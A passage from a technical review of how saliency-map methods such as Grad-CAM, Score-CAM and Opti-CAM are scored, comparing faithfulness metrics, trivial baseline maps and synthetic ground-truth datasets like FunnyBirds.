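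Some attention methods make one map for all classes. To compare Grad-CAM with them fairly, Poolpol and colleagues also averaged its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that positive and negative evidence wouldn't cancel. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475 and its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528, close to the 0.512 and 0.505 for random order. HiResCAM's deletion area hardly changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage over random order therefore depended on having a separate map for each class. Score-CAM may be at a similar disadvantage when computed from probabilities, because its maps can then look much the same for every class.

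## Learning the weights on the image being explained

Score-CAM tests each feature map as a separate mask and then adds the maps up, but it never tests the sum. The sum can therefore be a poor mask even though every weight in it comes from a measurement. Opti-CAM, by Zhang, Torres and colleagues, tests the sum directly. For each image, it adjusts the channel weights over many rounds to make the class score of the masked image as high as possible. Average Drop and Average Gain measure almost the same thing that Opti-CAM maximizes, so it is unclear how informative a good score on them is for such a map.

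### Opti-CAM step by step

1. Run the network on the image and store the feature maps of one layer.
2. Give each channel an adjustable number, uₖ.
3. Apply a softmax to these numbers across the channels. The results are the channel weights.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add them up.
5. Enlarge the sum to the size of the image and scale it to between 0 and 1.
6. Multiply the image by this map, run the network on the masked image and record the logit for the class.
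7. Compute the gradient of the logit with respect to each uₖ, and move each uₖ a little in the direction that raises the logit.
8. Return to step 3, and stop after a set number of rounds. The last map is the explanation.

As a formula, the search looks for

u* = argmax f_c(x × n(up(Σₖ softmax(u)ₖ Aₖ)))

where x is the image, f_c the logit for the class, "up" the enlargement and n the scaling. The network stays frozen and the stored feature maps don't change, so only the numbers uₖ move. Grad-CAM takes a single gradient, on the full image. Opti-CAM takes a new one in every round, on an image that the mask has already altered. A feature that is saturated in the full image can therefore start to have an effect once the mask has weakened it.

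The softmax prevents negative weights, as in Score-CAM, so Opti-CAM can push the weight of a harmful channel towards zero but can't subtract the channel. The softmax also makes the weights add up to 1, but this doesn't affect the map because the scaling in step 5 cancels any common factor.

The toy network from the first section illustrates the goal of the search. We assume that dimming a cell of the image dims both feature maps in that cell by the same fraction. The table gives the brightness of each cell and the network's response.

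| Mask | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | "Dog" logit | "Dog" probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Equal channel weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Original CAM | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.13 | 0.958 |
| Opti-CAM | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.963 |
| Both top cells in full | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 0.971 |

If all the uₖ start equal, the search steadily shifts almost all the weight to the first feature map. The resulting map scores higher than the original CAM on the logit and on Average Gain (90% against 89%), although the original CAM shows the positive evidence in its exact proportions. The top right cell holds a little evidence for "dog", so making it brighter raises the logit. The objective depends on whether a pixel helps, and barely on how much it helps compared with other pixels. Showing both top cells in full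 would score even higher, but no positive mixture of these two feature maps produces that mask.

The final channel weights don't show which channels mattered. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels with only 49 cells each, so very different sets of weights can produce the same map.

The amount of computation depends on the number of rounds. Each round takes one forward and one backward run, so even several hundred rounds need fewer runs than the 2,048 that Score-CAM needs on ResNet-50.

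### Extremal perturbation, a search with a size limit

Other methods search for the mask directly, without using feature maps. This is risky because a mask with a free value for every pixel can fool the network. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) address this problem in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. Two of them had found earlier that searching for perturbations with a large effect usually produces pathological patterns, so their method, extremal perturbation, fixes the area of the mask in advance and allows only smooth masks.

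The method fixes the area by sorting the mask's values and comparing them with a target list. For a mask of ten pixels that may show 20% of the image, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences, with a weight so large that the search has to match the target almost exactly. This also pushes every value towards 0 or 1, so the mask can't exceed its limit by partly showing many pixels. The method blurs hidden pixels instead of making them black.

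Fong and colleagues run the search at several mask sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, and pick the smallest mask whose logit reaches that of the full image. In one photo of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough to exceed the full image's logit. On 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the logit never fell as mask size increased among masks smaller than the chosen one.

Opti-CAM has no such limit on size. Its masks are smooth because they are mixtures of coarse feature maps, so it needs no smoothness penalty. Zhang, Torres and colleagues present this simplicity as an advantage over optimising a mask directly. But the mask can also show more of the image without penalty. A map of ones would give back the original logit, and brightening any region that holds evidence for the class raises the logit, so only regions that count against the class have to be dark.

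Fong and colleagues had already tried learning one number per channel. They multiplied the activations at a 528-channel layer of GoogLeNet by these numbers and limited how many channels could stay on. For a photo of a Leonberger dog, 25 channels were enough to reach the original logit. They then added up the weighted feature maps to get a heatmap, which is a CAM with learned weights. Opti-CAM differs mainly in applying the weighted sum to the image instead of the activations, and in not limiting the number of channels. In *A Novel Visual Interpretability for Deep Neural Networks by Optimizing Activation Maps*, Zhang, Rao and Yang started from a map with Grad-CAM's weights and then optimised it as a mask.

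### Opti-CAM's scores

Average Drop and Average Gain use the same masked image that Opti-CAM optimises, and differ from its objective only in using the class probability instead of the logit. Zhang, Torres and colleagues obtained these results for ResNet50.

| Method | Average Drop | Average Gain | Average Increase | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.8 | 1.6 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 28.1 |
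| Grad-CAM | 12.2 | 17.6 | 44.4 | 66.3 | 14.7 |
| Score-CAM | 8.6 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 16.3 |
| Extremal perturbation | 38.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 | 70.7 | 15.0 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.5 | 68.8 | 92.8 | 62.0 | 19.7 |

Opti-CAM does far better on the first three metrics. Its masked images raise the class probability on 92.8% of photos, compared with 56.7% for Score-CAM. On the remaining photos, the probability falls by an average of about 21% for Opti-CAM and 20% for Score-CAM, calculated by dividing Average Drop by the share of photos whose probability didn't rise. Opti-CAM therefore fails much less often than Score-CAM, but its failures are about as large.

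On insertion and deletion, Opti-CAM does worse than both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM. Its scores lie between those of Grad-CAM and Fake-CAM, whose pixel ranking contains no information. On VGG16, Opti-CAM also leads on the first three metrics, with an Average Drop of 1.3 and an Average Gain of 71.2. It again does worse than Grad-CAM on insertion (59.2 against 64.1), but slightly better on deletion (11.0 against 11.6).

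The gap is even wider on vision transformers. These networks have no convolutional filters, but each component of their patch vectors, laid out on the grid of patches, can serve as a feature map. Torres Figueroa gives the following scores for ViT-B and DeiT-B.

| Method | Average Drop, ViT-B | Average Drop, DeiT-B | Average Gain, ViT-B | Average Gain, DeiT-B | Average Increase, ViT-B | Average Increase, DeiT-B |
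|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 48.3 | 44.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.4 | 33.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 12.4 | 12.5 |
| Score-CAM | 32.0 | 53.6 | 6.2 | 2.2 | 33.0 | 12.2 |
| Extremal perturbation | 28.8 | 60.9 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 24.4 | 8.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 18.0 | 26.0 | 90.1 | 83.5 |

On ViT-B, a map took 16 seconds with Opti-CAM, 24 with Score-CAM, 134 with extremal perturbation and 0.14 with Grad-CAM.

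Opti-CAM's transformer maps appear to cover most of the image. Torres Figueroa also drew a box around each map and measured how badly it missed the annotator's box around the object. Fake-CAM, which highlights everything, had an error of 54.0 on both transformers. Opti-CAM's errors were 54.6 and 55.1, closer to Fake-CAM's than any other method's. Opti-CAM's error did not resemble Fake-CAM's on ResNet50, where it was 64.8 and Grad-CAM's was 65.8. This is only indirect evidence, since different boxes can have the same average error, but an objective with no limit on area would be expected to produce broad maps. The average brightness of the maps would measure coverage more directly.

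### Do insertion and deletion favour small maps?

Zhang, Torres and colleagues say Opti-CAM has weak results on insertion and deletion because these metrics favour small, compact maps. This is wrong about area, because both metrics use only the order of the pixels, as Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also note in *Learn to Rank*.

The claim makes more sense if it is about where the evidence lies. A map gets a very good deletion score only if it ranks a few decisive regions first. If the network's evidence is spread evenly over a photo, no map can score that well, and a broad map may be the accurate one. But this limits every method on that photo, so it doesn't explain why Opti-CAM scores below Grad-CAM.

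Extremal perturbation is a good test of the claim because its masks are compact by design. On ResNet50 it had the best insertion score, but its deletion score was no better than Grad-CAM's. On VGG16 it was worse than Grad-CAM on both insertion (61.1 against 64.1) and deletion (15.0 against 11.6). Its high insertion score on ResNet50 may come from the reference image, since Torres Figueroa's version of insertion starts from a blurred photo and extremal perturbation also hides pixels by blurring them. When Zhang and McMillan started from zeros instead, extremal perturbation scored 0.516 on ResNet50, below Grad-CAM's 0.563.

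A simpler explanation is that Opti-CAM's objective does little to reward ranking pixels well. Once the helpful regions are bright, their order hardly affects the logit. Poor ranking is a real weakness in a heatmap because people read the brightest region as the most important. Average Drop may correctly show that the highlighted region is enough for the prediction, while insertion correctly shows that the pixels inside it are poorly ranked.

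### Optimising the insertion score

Zhang and McMillan tested the effect of optimising insertion itself. They did not test Opti-CAM, so their results apply to it only by analogy.

Their optimiser, Ensemble Quantile Optimization, searches for five masks per image, which keep about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of it. Each mask must include everything the smaller ones show. For a mask α that should keep a fraction r of the P pixels, the search minimises

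−(class logit of the masked image) + 0.1 × |Σα − rP|

The second term penalizes departures from the intended area. During the search, hidden pixels take a random solid colour that changes at every step, so that the masks can't depend on one background. The average of the five masks gives a single ranking of the pixels.

Zhang and McMillan call this version unconstrained because nothing controls what happens inside the network, but it keeps the area penalty, which is essential for a good ranking. In a related version on VGG16, replacing the nested masks with a search that had no area constraint cut the insertion score from 0.512 to 0.127. Opti-CAM's score falls much less, probably because its feature maps already have some useful order, but it has no similar constraint to make it rank the strongest evidence first.

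The unconstrained optimiser reached an insertion score of 0.849 on ResNet50, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method. On VGG16 it reached 0.729, compared with 0.487. However, its deletion scores (0.207 and 0.185) were the worst of any method on both networks. The pixels that can produce the prediction on their own were therefore a poor guide to which pixels destroy it when removed.

The maps also looked wrong because the optimiser had scattered the highest-scoring pixels over many small fragments. Zhang and McMillan took the top 20% of pixels in each of 100 maps, and on average only 2.4% of these belonged to the largest connected patch.

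### The removal ratio and the black image

A model can classify a masked image correctly for a different reason than it did the original. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and test for it by removing the channels responsible for the original prediction.

1. Run the network on the original image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. In the last block of feature maps, set to zero the channel whose removal lowers this probability most. Repeat until the probability is at most half its original value.
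3. Run the insertion test on a map twice, first with the network intact and then with those channels held at zero.
4. Divide the second insertion area by the first.

The result is the removal ratio. A ratio near zero means that the insertion score depends on the channels the network originally relied on, while a ratio near one means that it barely depends on them. The channels are selected using only the original image, so they are the same for every map.

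On ResNet50, the unconstrained optimiser kept 82% of its insertion score without these channels, while the other methods in the main comparison kept between 38% and 46%. Its remaining score is roughly 0.70, higher than Grad-CAM's 0.563 with every channel intact. On VGG16, it kept 79%, while the others kept between 36% and 42%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels on VGG16 left every method with at least 99% of its score, so the loss depends on which channels are missing.

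A high ratio doesn't prove that the new evidence comes from channels that were irrelevant before. The removal stops once the probability has halved, so some remaining channels may also have supported the original prediction. A mask that made those channels respond more strongly would also get a high ratio. Removing more channels makes this explanation less likely. When Zhang and McMillan continued until the probability fell to a quarter, the unconstrained optimiser still kept 73% of its score on VGG16, and no other method kept more than 28%.

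The black-image test is easier to interpret. Zhang and McMillan started with an entirely black image and used the optimiser to find a mask that would make the network predict a chosen class. They repeated this for 999 ImageNet classes, leaving out the one the network already assigned to the black image. The networks classified the final masked image as the chosen class in 97.1% of trials for ResNet50, 94.7% for VGG16 and 99.5% for the transformer DeiT-Small.

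A black image contains no dog or teapot. The mask creates the evidence by switching each pixel between black and the replacement colour, which can form a pattern that the network recognises. On an ordinary photo, the shape of the mask could add evidence in the same way, and the insertion score would count it as evidence from the photo.

Opti-CAM has much less freedom to shape its mask than the unconstrained optimiser, because it can only mix the image's own feature maps, which it enlarges from a coarse grid. Extremal perturbation, which searches over smooth masks, had ordinary removal ratios of 41% on ResNet50 and 37% on VGG16. This suggests that smoothness prevents much of the problem and that Opti-CAM is less exposed to it. But extremal perturbation also limits the mask's area and Opti-CAM doesn't, so both tests would be worth running on Opti-CAM.

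### ClipGrad

Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, keeps the network's internal activations closer to their values on the original image. During the backward pass, it compares each activation on the masked image with its original value. If the search would move the activation farther from that value, it sets that part of the gradient to zero.

Suppose a unit has a value of 2 on the original image and 3 on the masked one. ClipGrad stops the search from raising that value further but still lets the search lower it. This removes some of the directions in which the search could improve the mask, but it doesn't change the network or hold any activation in place.

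The strict version applies this rule to both increases and decreases. A looser version blocks only increases in units that were inactive on the original image. The table gives the results on ResNet50.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Removal ratio | Chosen class from a black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 43% | Not tested |
| Score-CAM | 0.554 | 0.145 | 42% | Not tested |
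| Unconstrained optimiser | 0.849 | 0.207 | 82% | 97.1% |
| With strict ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 42% | 0.1% |
| With looser ClipGrad | 0.626 | 0.093 | 46% | 0.1% |

ClipGrad removes most of the gain in insertion, which suggests that much of the gain came from rerouting. The remaining scores are still better than Grad-CAM's on both insertion and deletion. On VGG16, the strict version scores better than Grad-CAM on insertion (0.512 against 0.453) but worse on deletion (0.117 against 0.102). The looser version scores better on both.

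The two tests can give conflicting results. Another version of ClipGrad, which blocks only decreases, had a normal removal ratio of 42% on VGG16 but produced the chosen class from a black image in 95.2% of trials. A normal removal ratio therefore doesn't rule out that the mask is creating evidence that isn't in the image.

Zhang and McMillan acknowledge limits to their approach. Masking an image always changes the activations to some extent, and no known removal ratio marks the point where a map stops being faithful, so their measures can rank methods but can't establish that any one of them is faithful. The ratio also depends on the layer, the order in which the procedure picks channels and when it stops. Setting channels to zero can itself put the network in a state that no real image would produce.

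The evidence is weaker for transformers. On DeiT-Small, the test removes patches instead of channels, and the unconstrained optimiser's ratio of 45% was slightly lower than those of two established methods (46% and 47%). The case against the optimiser on this model depends mostly on the black-image test and the change in activations. Zhang and McMillan showed rerouting only with zero, blurred and solid-colour references, and they suggest that ROAD's filling or very small pixel changes might reduce rerouting.

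### Methods that optimise a metric on purpose

Several recent papers treat optimising a metric as a sensible way to produce explanations. The risk of this approach depends partly on how much freedom the search has.

SyCAM, introduced by Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025) in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, searches for a formula that sets the channel weights and applies the same formula to every image. The formula can add and multiply Grad-CAM's average gradients, Score-CAM's class scores and Ablation-CAM's weights, and it can keep only the largest gradients. SyCAM tries these combinations one by one and keeps a new formula if that formula improves the average score and does better than the current best on at least half of the images.

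The search first minimised Average Drop on VGG16, using 2,510 photos. When it could use only gradients, it found a known formula for Grad-CAM++, with an Average Drop of 20.5%. With all the ingredients, the best formula was the sum of Score-CAM's and Ablation-CAM's weights, at 15.6%. Score-CAM alone scored 16.2%, so hours of searching gained only 0.6 percentage points. That gain may be partly luck, since the search chose the best of many formulas using the same photos it reported the score on. However, one short formula can't produce a different misleading pattern for every image.

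SyCAM can optimise any metric, including agreement with experts. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used it on chest X-rays to find formulas whose maps match the regions marked as ground truth. Such maps may be more useful for locating disease, but they would hide a model's reliance on a shortcut such as the metal token.

In Ra-NEM, Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce the maps. For each training image, they choose at random how many pixels to keep, keep the ones the map ranks highest, and replace the rest. The loss depends on the class probability for the resulting image. Because the number of pixels varies, the average loss reflects the whole insertion curve. They train on 10,000 images with black, blurred and random replacements, and the trained network produces a map in 0.004 seconds.

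Ra-NEM had the best average difference between insertion and deletion, at 0.494 over four networks, compared with 0.422 for RISE and 0.390 for Grad-CAM++. It came first on three of the networks but fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. It also did well on a measure it didn't directly optimize. On ResNet50, removing 16.8% of the image in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change the predicted class, while RISE's order required 24.2%.

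Møller and colleagues defend these curves as training targets because researchers widely accept them as measures of faithfulness. They also argue that using several replacements and varying the number of pixels keeps the results from depending on any one setting. This addresses the concern about arbitrary settings but not the one about rerouting, since the unconstrained optimiser also covered a range of sizes and used random colours.

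They also randomised the weights of the explained network and found that Ra-NEM's maps changed almost completely, with a rank correlation of only 0.051. They take this as evidence that Ra-NEM hasn't learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. The evidence is weak, because Ra-NEM uses the explained network's internal features. Randomising the network scrambles those features, so even a second network that only outlined objects would produce very different maps.

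Schinagl and colleagues train AHA, a similar network for vision transformers, to lower deletion scores and raise insertion scores. Sorting pixels has no useful gradient, so they replace the strict order with a soft one, in which a pixel can belong partly to several ranks. Because training on single pixels could teach the method to exploit quirks of the classifier, they rank whole regions during training, change the regions' size and position at random, and penalise isolated bright spots. An optional search of a few steps adapts the map to the image being explained.

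The table gives their results, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred references, for the class that a ViT-B/16 network predicted. For each image, MDA searches for the patch order with the best insertion and deletion scores. TIS scores patches by removing subsets of them from the transformer's input and doesn't optimise a metric.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Average Drop | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
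| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7 | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 | 0.016 |
| AHA with three further steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 12.5 | 0.547 |

AHA with the extra steps leads on the two metrics it optimises. Schinagl and colleagues report that it also does well on ROAD and other tests it wasn't trained for, which is better evidence than that lead. They still call insertion and deletion proxies with known shortcomings. Unlike a search on each image, a trained explainer has the weakness of predicting what the classifier used instead of measuring it. Møller and colleagues think this is why Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area.

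MDA optimises the pixel order and does well on it, but almost half the class probability is lost when its map masks the image. Opti-CAM keeps the probability but ranks the pixels less well. TIS optimises none of these metrics, yet it has the lowest Average Drop in the table and comes close to AHA's best scores on insertion and deletion.

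## Testing the metrics against known answers

The metrics described so far often rank the same maps differently, so they can't all be good guides to faithfulness. Researchers can test a metric by scoring a trivial map, which should do badly. They can also build images for which they know the right answer and check whether more accurate maps score better. When they don't know the right answer, they can still check whether the metric ranks explanation methods consistently across images.

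### A half-bright map

Poppi and colleagues designed ADCC to catch Fake-CAM, the map of ones, and its complexity term does so. Domeniconi and colleagues evaded that term with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. These two pixels keep the other values at 0.5 when the software scales the map to between 0 and 1.

HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is perfect. Its average value is 0.5, which makes one minus complexity 0.5 as well. The masked image is the whole photo at half brightness, and a network can often still recognise it. If the class probability doesn't drop at all,

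ADCC = 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75

Even if the dimming lowers the class probability by a fifth, HalfCAM's ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.25) = 0.71, compared with only 0.535 for Grad-CAM on VGG16 in Poppi and colleagues' results. A darker map, with a value of 0.25 nearly everywhere, would score 0.90 with no drop in class probability and 0.80 with a drop of 30%.

Domeniconi and colleagues compared HalfCAM, Fake-CAM and a map of random values with real CAMs on 1,000 ImageNet photos and four networks. HalfCAM scored about as well as the real methods on Average Drop and ADCC. All three trivial maps scored low on ROAD, which compares the class probability after removing the least relevant pixels with the probability after removing the most relevant ones.

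Their own metric, ARCC, is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

ARCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/ROAD]

HalfCAM ranks nearly all pixels equally, so the order in which pixels are removed does not depend on the network, and its ROAD score should be close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, its ARCC would be 3/(1 + 2 + 50) ≈ 0.06.

Unlike ROAD, ARCC also depends on a map's brightness. Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in a Grad-CAM++ map, which turns a barely visible 0.01 into 0.56 but doesn't change how the pixels rank. The ROAD score stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. The drop seems right, because anyone looking at the altered map would think the network had used most of the photo.

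The ARCC formula fails when ROAD is negative, which happens if removing the "most relevant" pixels does less harm than removing the least relevant ones. For a map with HalfCAM's coherency and complexity, a ROAD score of −0.30 gives an ARCC of −9, and a score of −0.35 gives +21, although ARCC should not exceed 1. Software that computes ARCC therefore needs a rule for negative ROAD scores, such as setting ARCC to zero.

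### Shapes on backgrounds that carry no information

A metric that rejects trivial maps may still rank real ones badly. To test this, Domeniconi and colleagues made a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, placed on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. A network must identify which of the six shapes an image contains. The colour, size, rotation and position of the shapes vary at random, and some shapes are very small. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so the background gives no clue to the class, and the correct map marks only the shape.

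Domeniconi and colleagues trained four networks, which were ResNet18, VGG11, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer Swin-Tiny. All reached about 99% accuracy on test images with new backgrounds. The researchers then made maps with ten methods. Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, Score-CAM, ShapleyCAM and Guided Grad-CAM are CAMs or close relatives. The other five were LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

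In these tests, a map's accuracy is its cosine similarity with the correct map, which is 0 if the two don't overlap. A good metric should give higher scores to maps with higher similarity.

The main weakness of this design is that it assumes an accurate network uses the whole shape. A single corner is enough to tell a filled square from a filled circle. If a network relied on a region covering a quarter of the square, a perfectly faithful map would highlight only that region, and its cosine similarity with the correct map would be √(1/4) = 0.5. A poor map that covered the square and three times as much background would get the same score.

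The high accuracy shows that the networks didn't need the background to tell the classes apart, but the background could still have influenced them. A round face in the crowd might slightly raise the score for "circle", and a faithful map for "circle" would then include it. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, raises the same problem. An imperfect trained model may not use the features that determine the label, even when the dataset's designers know what those features are.

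### Birds with removable parts

One way around this problem is to measure what the network uses. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created 50 species of cartoon bird by combining four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six pairs of wings. They render the images by computer, so they can remove a beak and draw what would be behind it instead of leaving a black patch. They estimate the importance of a part by how far the logit falls when they remove it.

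The 50,000 training images also include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is not an out-of-distribution input. When the remaining parts fit several species, the training label assigns equal probability to each.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. The shapes dataset identifies the first kind of feature and FunnyBirds the second, so only the shapes dataset needs a nearly perfect network. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reduced the FunnyBirds to black-and-white silhouettes and used a network with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall), but they could still measure how much each bird part mattered to the network's predictions.

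The FunnyBirds score is the average of three components:

- **Completeness** tests whether the parts that the map highlights are enough for the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map leaves out parts that don't matter.
- **Correctness** is the rank correlation between the brightness of the map on each part and the part's measured importance, rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation.
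- **Contrastivity** tests whether the map moves to the right parts when it has to explain a different species.

Measuring importance by removing one part at a time can mislead, because the parts are often redundant. The 50 species are a random sample of 2,592 possible combinations. For any given bird, 21 of these combinations differ from it in only one part, and the chance that none of them is in the sample is about two thirds. So for most species, any four parts are enough to identify the bird, and an ideal network would still classify it with full confidence whichever single part was missing. The logits may still fall by different amounts, but the network may have used a part even if removing it causes only a small fall. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground truth" assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately.

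The tests covered Grad-CAM and RISE but not Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM. Both methods tended to give incomplete explanations, which may be because their maps are coarse and the parts are small. Every method tested was weak on correctness. The methods often found the important areas but could not rank them reliably.

### Which metrics matched the answers

Domeniconi and colleagues ran the same networks and methods on FunnyBirds. They correlated each metric with the FunnyBirds score, as they had correlated it with cosine similarity on the shapes. Average Drop had the lowest correlation of any metric on both datasets. ARCC had the highest on the shapes, but on FunnyBirds ARCC and ROAD were too close to tell which was highest. The results appear only in a chart, and its caption mentions both Pearson and Spearman correlations, so it is unclear which the chart shows.

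Average Drop's poor result is expected from the earlier evidence, since the metric doesn't penalise a map for covering too much. But the paper's printed formula has the masked probability in the denominator. If this isn't a misprint, a few images with enormous drops could have badly distorted the Pearson correlation.

ARCC's lead over ROAD on the shapes is weak evidence that it is a better metric. ARCC's complexity term rewards small maps, and the correct maps in this dataset are often small by design. The lead disappeared on FunnyBirds, which uses a different standard of accuracy. ROAD also has an advantage there, because ROAD and the FunnyBirds score both depend on how the output changes when part of the image is missing.

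The results may also not apply to CAMs as people normally use them. Domeniconi and colleagues computed every CAM at the end of the network's shallowest stage, where the maps are detailed but noisy, while most studies use the last convolutional layer. They also say their shapes lack the variety of natural scenes, and they plan to add more kinds of object, more complex backgrounds and objects that partly hide each other.

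### Object boxes as the right answer

For ordinary photographs, a box that an annotator has drawn around the object usually stands in for a correct map. The box is a good substitute only if the network used only the object. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, classifies comparisons with human annotations as tests of plausibility, not faithfulness.

In the box test that Zhang, Torres and colleagues ran on VGG16, Average Drop was 67.2% for the box alone and 44.0% for the background alone. They also split each method's map along the edge of the box and scored the two parts separately.

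| Map | Average Drop, whole map | Part inside the box | Part outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 15.0 | 72.6 | 52.1 |
| Score-CAM | 12.5 | 71.5 | 50.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 1.4 | 62.5 | 34.8 |
| Fake-CAM | 0.5 | 67.2 | 44.1 |

For every method tested, the part of the map outside the box around the object preserved more of the class probability than the part inside. The comparison is unfair because the two masks hide different amounts of the image, so it doesn't establish that the background contributes more to VGG16's predictions than the object does.

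Another of their measures, energy in the box, is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the box. Fake-CAM is equally bright almost everywhere, so its score of 28.5% is also the average share of the photo that the box covers. If the same photos went into both tests, about 71% of the image was black when only the box was shown, compared with about 29% when only the background was shown. The larger black area could explain much of the larger drop.

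The result for the background is stronger evidence that the network uses context. With the object hidden, VGG16 kept on average at least 56% of the class probability. The black rectangle itself would normally lower this figure, so it may understate how much information the background carries. However, the rectangle's size and shape might also be a clue to the class, since a long, low box fits a snake better than a tricycle. Hiding a random region of the same size, or filling the hidden area with a blurred copy, would help separate these effects.

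Despite this reliance on context, many papers report how well their maps fit such boxes. The pointing game counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside the box, and pixel-wise F1 measures the overlap between the highlighted area and the box. Here are some of Zhang, Torres and colleagues' results for ResNet50 (higher is better).

| Method | Pointing game | Energy in the box | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
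| Fake-CAM | 99.8 | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 69.8 | 33.3 | 49.8 |
| Score-CAM | 68.7 | 32.4 | 49.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 69.9 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Extremal perturbation | 64.8 | 38.2 | 37.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 59.4 | 30.5 | 47.3 |

Fake-CAM, which contains no information, has the best score on five of the seven localisation measures, on both ResNet50 and VGG16. Its pointing game score of 99.8 probably comes from how ties are handled. Almost all its pixels share the highest value, and the software seems to count a success if any of them is in the box. Picking one of the tied pixels at random would give a score of about 28.5. Fake-CAM comes last on energy in the box, but it is less than five percentage points behind Grad-CAM.

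The grid pointing game needs no boxes. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe a version that joins four photos of different classes into one image. They use only photos that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence. The score for a class is the share of the map's positive values that falls on the right photo:

L = (sum of positive values in the right cell) / (sum of positive values in all four cells)

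A flat map gets 0.25 and an ideal one gets 1. The background of each photo counts as part of the right answer, which removes the main problem with boxes. But a network may find evidence for a class in another cell. In one of Rao and colleagues' grids, two cells held dogs of different breeds, and the features of one dog affected the logit for the other's breed. A map that highlighted both dogs would be faithful but would lose points. Rao and colleagues therefore also tested networks in which the other cells cannot affect the score.

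### Do metrics rank methods consistently?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) had no correct maps for realistic networks. They had tried generating images from known rules, but this worked only with very simple models, and the results didn't match what they saw with more complex ones. So they borrowed two concepts from psychological testing, validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) and reliability (whether it gives consistent results).

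They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no better than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. Tomsett and colleagues used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, one small network, four explanation methods (none of them a CAM) and an edge detector, whose output doesn't depend on the network. The table shows alpha for some of their tests, with the edge detector included.

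| Test | Removed pixels become the mean colour | Removed pixels become random colours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 most relevant pixels removed | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 100 least relevant pixels removed | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels removed | 0.18 | 0.10 |

The highest value, 0.48, means the rankings from different images disagreed about half as much as they would by chance. Even this agreement comes partly from the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. Without it, the value falls to 0.37.

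Changing the order of removal also reversed the ranking of the methods. Removing the least relevant pixels first put the edge detector among the two best methods, although it contains no information about the network. It gives its lowest values to large areas of even colour, and replacing those areas with the mean colour does little damage.

A low alpha doesn't prove that a metric is invalid. One method may be more faithful on frogs and another on ships, so even a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image. Averages over thousands of images can also be stable when single images disagree, as they were in Tomsett and colleagues' tests, where the confidence intervals were narrow. But a method's average score is a poor guide to whether its map of a particular image is better than another method's. ARCC has the same limitation. On VGG11, Score-CAM averaged 0.24 and ShapleyCAM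 0.44 in Domeniconi and colleagues' tests, but the standard deviations across images were 0.32 and 0.35, so the order probably reverses on many images.

Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight datasets with more metrics and methods, including Score-CAM. Most metrics again had a low alpha, and no general-purpose faithfulness metric was the most consistent on every dataset.

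### Fourteen metrics and three dummy maps

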